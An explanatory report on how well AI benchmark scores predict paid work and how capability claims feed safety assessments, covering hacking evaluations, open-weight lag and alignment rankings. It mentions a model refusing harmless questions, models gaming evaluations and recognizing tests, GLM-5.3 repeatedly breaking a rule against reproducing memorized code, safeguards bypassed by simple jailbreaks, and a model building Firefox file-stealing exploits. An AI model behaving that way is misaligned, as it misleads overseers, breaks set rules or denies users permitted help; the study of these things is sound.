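Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in late October, with Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. The three models completed 51, 50 and 43 freelance projects, respectively. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the public ranking and the paid work agree well for these models.

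Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, but its lead on most other tests in Anthropic's table was much smaller. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the last column below compares the models' odds of success.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable's odds divided by Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 2.6 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 1.4 |
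| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, with tools) | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 1.4 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 1.2 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 1.2 |

Among the tests for which Anthropic reports both Claude models' scores, only a robotics simulation showed a larger gap than the Remote Labor Index. One likely reason is that a freelance project fails if any important part is poor, so a small advantage at each step adds up. Mowshowitz's impression in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) fits this explanation. He considers Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but worth using for long or difficult tasks. Fable 5.2 can also be slow and expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it leads the Artificial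 Analysis index with 65 points but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

Tests of office work don't always give similar results. On AA-Briefcase, another knowledge-work test in Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1,800, slightly above Fable 5.2's 1,785 and far above Astra's 1,569. But Opus and Astra completed almost the same number of freelance projects. A buyer would have to know which test is more like their own work.

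Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the grading criteria. A follow-up in November added Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

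These results are weak evidence on whether a developer's source of income matters. The most suggestive case is an older model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which completed only three of the 240 freelance projects even though Lambert considered its benchmark scores outstanding. Claude Opus 4.5 completed nine and GPT-5.2 six. The first hypothesis would predict this result for a company that earns most of its income from advertising, but the numbers are so small that luck could explain the difference. Anthropic's table gives no Remote Labor Index score for Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the pattern lasted.

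### Best and reliable performance

People who pay for work need a model to succeed nearly every time, whereas people assessing its dangers may care more about the best it can do. Most rankings show neither, because they average over single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this average hides. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each and gave all 544 questions to each model six times.

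To pass a group of four questions, a model has to answer each one correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in all. The researchers estimate the chance of this from the six attempts. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The score for the group is the product of its four results. A model that makes a single mistake in 24 attempts is therefore right 96% of the time but scores only 33% for consistency on that group.

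| Model | Correct on one try | Correct consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single tries but by 29 points on consistency. Opus declined to answer some harmless questions, which accounts for about 4 points of that gap.

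A single-try ranking can't distinguish a model that always fails the same few questions from one that fails at random. Suppose model A always gets the same 4 questions in 100 wrong, while model B has a 4% chance of getting any question wrong. Both score 96% on a single try. If each has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, A still scores 96% but B drops to 85%. A customer can learn which jobs not to give A, but has to check everything B does. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

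The size of the drop depends partly on the strict requirement of 16 correct answers and on the researchers' decision to keep only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without tools also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original versions right on one try, a lower score than any of the top five models achieved, and nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly.

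Consistency on simple questions is also a poor guide to which models finish paid projects. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Fable 5.2 on consistency but completed only half as many freelance projects. The exam did not let models use tools or look again, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On a freelance project, an agent can open its work, notice a mistake and fix it.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

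In open-source software, the equivalent of the reasonable client is the maintainer, who decides which changes to merge into the code. METR (2026) asked whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI has since stopped using. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

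METR also had the maintainers review human-written changes, to account for how often they reject good work. On average, the share of AI-written changes they would merge was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Some of the rejected code was badly written, some broke other parts of the program and some didn't fix the problem.

The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date. METR also notes that the agents could not revise their code after feedback, whereas a human programmer would. Passing a project's tests is probably still a different standard from satisfying the people who run it. OpenAI similarly says the overly strict tests it found exist because programmers usually write tests to check one particular change, after long discussions that the model has no access to.

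*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports more recent results on 21 real tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, with three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 attempts and solved 20 tasks at least once. It must therefore have solved 18 or 19 tasks on all three attempts, so on this kind of work it reliably solved nearly all the tasks it could solve at all.

### Trials with working programmers

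Even AI-written code that a maintainer would merge may not save time, because someone has to write the instructions and check the result. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show whether current models save time.

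METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included a slowdown. METR (2026) called the data unreliable in its February follow-up. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and many of those who did held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which probably made the estimated benefit too small.

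*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. That suggests developers have some idea of when AI will help. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

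Other estimates are much higher but rest on weaker methods. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said that AI tools made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output there, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

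These trials all compare working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether high-ranking models save more time than lower-ranking ones. A trial that randomly assigned developers to different models would be more useful for choosing a model, and developers might be less likely to refuse.

### The missing open-weight models

Very few of these tests included open-weight models. None of the 15 entries on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard is an open-weight model, though three are versions of Manus, an agent product whose underlying models the leaderboard doesn't name. Later results from Anthropic add only closed models. Kelly and colleagues tested 29 models, all of them closed and from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's summary of the maintainer study gives no separate result for open-weight models.

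A few other tests included models from developers that release weights, but their tasks were either limited to programming or not jobs that a client had already bought. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on computer-generated tasks from nine occupations. Kryukov and Petrov ran Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, but only on their 21 programming tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) included new Chinese models in a test of 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law, which specialist data companies helped write.

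The best evidence on paid work therefore can't show whether open-weight models do worse on it than closed models with similar public scores. They might do much worse, as results from the private software tests suggested, or about as well. Finding out would not be very expensive. Running one model on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000, at $50 per project, and three people would need about 46 hours each to assess the results at the original judges' pace. The Center for AI Safety invites developers to get in touch to have a model evaluated.

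## Reading capability claims in safety assessments

Buyers use capability scores to choose which model to pay for. Developers and governments also use them to decide whether a model is safe to release and to estimate how long everyone else has to prepare for it. A misleading score can do more damage in a safety decision than in a purchase, because nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital the way a disappointed customer can cancel a subscription.

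### Where scores enter safety decisions

Many AI developers have published frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most such efforts are still voluntary.

OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, a few weeks before releasing the model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the framework's top level. SecurityWeek reported that this classification required extra safeguards before release. Being unable to rule out the danger was enough for the classification, even without proof that Astra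 was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies reasoning in the same way about biological weapons in 2025. This rule works well when test results are ambiguous, but it offers no protection when a poor test makes a dangerous model look clearly weak.

Governments run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed and in which the testers planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical"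 rating for both Astra models.

The test conditions favored the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The error makes the 12 out of 12 result a poor estimate of what would happen to a real company, but if Sol had the same head start, it can't explain why only the newer models got in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

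Policymakers also need to know when models that anyone can download will match a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report* cites Arena and public benchmarks on this gap, but neither measures it well. Arena records which answers people like, and open-weight models have trailed by fewer months on public benchmarks than on private ones. They also don't measure how well a model can break into a network or help someone grow a virus, so a government that applies the general gap to a specific danger assumes that all abilities spread at the same speed.

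### When a low score is worth having

Developers want high scores on general tests, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a launch, limit who may buy the model and require costly safeguards. This gives developers a financial incentive to score low on such tests. The incentive should be strongest for models close to a threshold, where a few points determine whether the restrictions apply.

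A developer can get a low score without cheating by putting little work into elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. It could allow one attempt instead of sixteen, stop runs early, or use a simple harness. Changing the harness moved Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 35 points, so weak elicitation could make a model look much less capable than it is. A company has a commercial reason to look for the better harness when a score is going into a launch table, but not when it is going into a risk assessment.

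Picking the best of many results makes a model look better in a ranking than customers will find it. In a risk assessment, however, it is close to what an attacker would do, so the best result across versions, settings and attempts is often the right one to report, and an average may be too reassuring. OpenAI already does something like this on its own simulated networks, where it makes 16 attempts and reports whether any of them worked.

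Low scores can mislead even if the developer is honest and tries hard. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Developers also have reasons to want a high score, especially in hacking, where people who want to fix software need much the same skills as people who want to attack it. OpenAI, which sells to those who want to fix software, made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 in June. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai did publish hacking scores when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, warned that the model was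 very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access.

A high score is also less likely to lead to government review for a developer that releases weights, at least in the United States. The White House's voluntary review of hacking risks covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That could change if the government decides to regulate open models.

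Developers should have less reason to advertise a model's ability to help with biological weapons than its hacking ability, because few legitimate customers want that help. If incentives shape test results, hacking scores should tend to be too high and biology scores too low. The public cases can't settle whether this happens, because boasts are easy to find, but a developer that tested its model half-heartedly to avoid restrictions would not announce it.

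### Whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general sale because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access, including up to $100 million in free use, so that they could secure their software first. Skeptics saw the claim that the model was too dangerous for outsiders to test as good publicity. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

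In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two claims that Anthropic had made together. The claims were that Mythos Preview was much better at two things an attacker needs to do: find flaws in software and build exploits, which are attacks that turn a known flaw into unauthorized control of a program.

For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of its general capability index method. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the index is stronger evidence that Mythos was ahead of the trend than that it was ahead of GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber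 capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Part of the public argument arose because people were discussing two different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one in April. Scores on several of the first benchmarks used for the comparison were also already near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would have produced only a small difference in scores, and the gap became visible only when harder tests appeared.

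The claim about finding flaws was harder to check. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may not be the only cause of the increase, because Anthropic had just given people up to $100 million worth of access to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

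The best test was probably curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves reviewers a lot of work.

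Anthropic had a commercial interest in its claims, but it was right about exploits. Its claim about discovery was plausible, but the public data could not show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the money spent. Epoch's index doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because many of its scores came from developers' own reports.

### Why an unreliable model can be dangerous

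A model that fails at most paid work could still do a lot of harm, because some kinds of harm require only one success, whereas many kinds of useful work need a model to succeed nearly every time.

Suppose a model completes a task on 5% of its attempts. A customer would have to pay for about 20 attempts, and check all of them, to get one good result. For most work that is worse than hiring a person. An attacker who can try again cares about a different number. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, then

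chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Checking the results takes almost no effort, because the stolen file either arrives or doesn't. Unlike a good freelance project, which satisfies one client, one working exploit may be usable against millions of people.

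UK AISI estimated that a long run against one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek, the weaker model, about 71 times for the price of one Claude run.

However, the argument holds only if failures use few resources, don't alert the defenders, and happen for different reasons. Retrying makes an unreliable ability usable, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail on the sixtieth attempt as it did on the first. DeepSeek's model did get less far than Opus on those networks.

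#### The Firefox exploits

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model from August 2026, meets most of these conditions. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the program's source code before users receive them, and an attacker who reads a fix can work out what was broken. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to do this using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

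GLM-5.3 built a web page that read a file from a Firefox user's computer and sent it to the attacker. The user only had to load the page. The model did this for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. In one case, the model used a published fix to gain control of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. It then worked through crashes and failed attempts until it had a chain of attacks that got past those protections. None of the companies that ran the model for the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

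A buyer would not have called the model reliable at exploiting software flaws. According to Z.ai figures reported in noze's *GLM-5.3*, it had solved 105 of the 869 tasks (12%) in ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, within a two-hour limit. The Firefox attacks gave it far more time and a choice of targets. Results for Mythos Preview suggest that a choice of targets can matter a great deal. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes (44%), and an attacker needs a working exploit from only one of the fixes in a release. If a release contained five fixes and each had an independent 44% chance of yielding an exploit, the attacker would succeed 95% of the time.

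The figure of $1,000 leaves out most of what the research cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A criminal would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make later attacks harder. The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 on repeated attempts to break into Google's Chrome, all of which failed.

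GLM-5.3 shows that a low success rate on a benchmark can coexist with a serious and repeatable attack. It is also widely used and has many legitimate uses, so it is not an example of a model that is dangerous but useless.

#### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a February 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

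One explanation is that laboratory work is hard to retry. A novice who contaminates a cell culture loses days and materials, may not know what went wrong, and still has to do the next step by hand. A model can answer every question correctly and still leave the hardest part, the physical work, to the novice. High scores on written biology tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner, just as low scores on hacking tasks may understate how much it helps an attacker.

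The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. "No significant difference" means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, and when few people finish, a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose 5% of novices could complete the tasks without AI. With about 76 people in each group, a model that doubled this rate would produce around eight successes, compared with four in the group without AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The models also dated from mid-2025, and the people of most concern may have more training than novices. Keeping biological safeguards after this result was therefore consistent with the evidence.

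### From a threshold to a deadline

When a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, defenders have time to prepare before an open-weight model does the same. UK AISI treats this gap as a window for preparation. The obvious way to estimate when the window will close is to add the usual lag to the date the closed model crossed the threshold. Barry estimates that lag for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

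| Assumed lag | If a closed model crosses in January | Counting from Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's general index) | May | August 2026 |
| 6–7 months (Barry, hacking) | July–August | October–November 2026 |
| 8–10 months (private benchmarks) | September–November | December 2026–February 2027 |

A company that starts replacing vulnerable software in January and needs six months will finish in July. That is two months too late for the first row and at least two months early for the last.

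Events since April show that much also depends on how the threshold is defined. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar access to end-to-end exploits "have now arrived", which would make the four-month estimate nearly right. But Barry's index put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so by that measure the deadline had not yet passed.

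The simple sum is less reliable when a model leaps ahead of the trend. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, and open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the trend, they will need 13 or 14 months to match it, until May or June 2027. The estimated deadline for matching this one closed model therefore ranges from August 2026 to mid-2027. UK AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April 2026.

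Averages can also be falsely reassuring, because the deadline depends on whichever open-weight developer reaches a capability first. The lead in hacking changed quickly in 2026. GLM-5.2 held it in June, and CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better, with 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 followed in August. A forecast based on one company's progress would have missed these changes.

Planners can decide when to prepare without knowing which lag is right. Suppose preparing four months too early would waste $1 million and preparing four months too late would cost $10 million. Preparing for the shorter lag then makes sense if it has more than a 10% chance of being correct. Tuning for public benchmarks may partly explain the short estimates, but that only matters to this decision if it makes an early arrival very unlikely.

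Being late is a serious problem partly because nobody can recall released weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have copied the weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai restricted access only temporarily, for two weeks of testing with vetted partners, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after release.

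A safety assessment of an open-weight model has to cover what people may do with the model later. Better harnesses will appear, and others will train the model further. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when that happens and respond to the results, but an open-weight developer has to leave a safety margin for these changes before release.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards had blocked American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). UK AISI also lists private hosting, safety research and independence from any one supplier among the benefits of open weights. The calculation above would change if early restrictions left many organizations less able to defend themselves.

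### Ranking models by alignment

Developers want some safety scores to be high. OpenAI reported that Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena's Alignment Index now also publicly ranks models on alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. Developers who tuned their models for votes on Arena may also tune them for this index. Arena also sells evaluations to many of the companies it ranks.

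Customers rarely see how a model behaves when it has the chance to cheat, so a developer that spends money on preventing cheating gets little credit for it. A public ranking of this kind would give that developer some credit, and might reward companies for caution that their customers never ask for.

But a model can learn to look well behaved without being so, and a test that checks only results will not detect this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a rule against reproducing code from memory, and the model repeatedly broke it on its way to correct answers. Irregular warned that rewarding correct answers reached this way in training could teach a model to break more rules. Models that recognize a test could also look better behaved than they are, without any tuning by the developer.

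Tuning could also make models less useful. A developer can raise a refusal score by having its model turn down anything that looks suspicious, including harmless requests from paying customers. An index would need to penalize refusals of harmless requests.

An open-weight model's alignment rank describes only the version the developer released, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. An open-weight model and a closed one could therefore have the same rank but pose very different risks to the public.

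### Reading two launch claims

In August 2026, Z.ai reported that its new model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a hacking test that involves reproducing known software flaws, and had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, another hacking test. Readers can ask the same questions about these scores that buyers ask about a launch table, but the same answer can support a different conclusion in a safety assessment.

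Neither score describes exactly what the public received. Z.ai announced its results two weeks before it released the weights and said it would use the time to strengthen the model's controls. Those controls made little difference in tests of the released version. It refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The second result comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result agrees with it. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench without its usual safeguards. That would be misleading in an advertisement, but it is the right way to measure what the model could do if somebody got around them.

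The tests give both developers an advantage. CyberGym consists of 1,507 past flaws and ExploitBench of 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a model may have seen the repaired code in training. When Irregular examined GLM-5.3's successful runs in a separate test of finding flaws, memorized code had contributed to about 80% of them. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. OpenAI's evidence is stronger on this point because Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorized.

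In June, Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was essentially exhausted, partly because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the particular flaw described. noze notes a similar problem in exploit testing, where the share of successes that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. GLM-5.3's narrow lead over two American models on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that it is better at hacking. It scored below both on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own results.

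Both companies ran their own tests, so results from outside testers deserve more weight. Barry's index lowers GLM-5.3's rank, placing it six to seven months behind the best closed models, but the Firefox experiment confirms that the model is dangerous. For Astra, the outside results mostly support OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This seems to conflict with the UK institute's finding that Astra broke into a carefully secured network. The setup error may explain part of the difference, and the two testers used different targets.

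The number of attempts allowed can change how two models compare. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, or 23%, and Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same benchmark. Irregular counted a scenario for GLM-5.3 if any attempt succeeded, whereas the Mythos figure is the share of single runs that succeeded, so GLM-5.3's single-run rate could be much lower than 23%. The single-run rate is the fairer measure for a buyer, but three complete attacks by a model that anyone can download matter to a defender however many attempts they took.

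Repeated attempts also weaken OpenAI's claim about safeguards. If Astra declines 91.5% of attempts to trick it, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can watch for a user who keeps trying and close the account. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but not for people who run the weights themselves.

Both claims leave out most of what an attack on a real organization involves. CyberGym only tests whether a model can make a program crash, and ExploitBench covers a single component of a browser. Neither tests whether a model can avoid detection, a skill on which Irregular scored Astra at 52%, up from 51% for its predecessor. The UK institute's network had no defenders. A company with an alert security team is probably safer than the perfect scores suggest.

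Underestimating GLM-5.3's capabilities would do more harm than overestimating them, because Z.ai could not take the weights back once somebody discovered what they could do. This is a reason to discount Z.ai's boast about rank but take its warning about hacking seriously. If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, it could still have added safeguards or withdrawn the model after the first sign of trouble, though that would not have helped the first victims. If it rated Astra too high, defenders lost some access to a useful tool, which OpenAI can restore if it gets better evidence.
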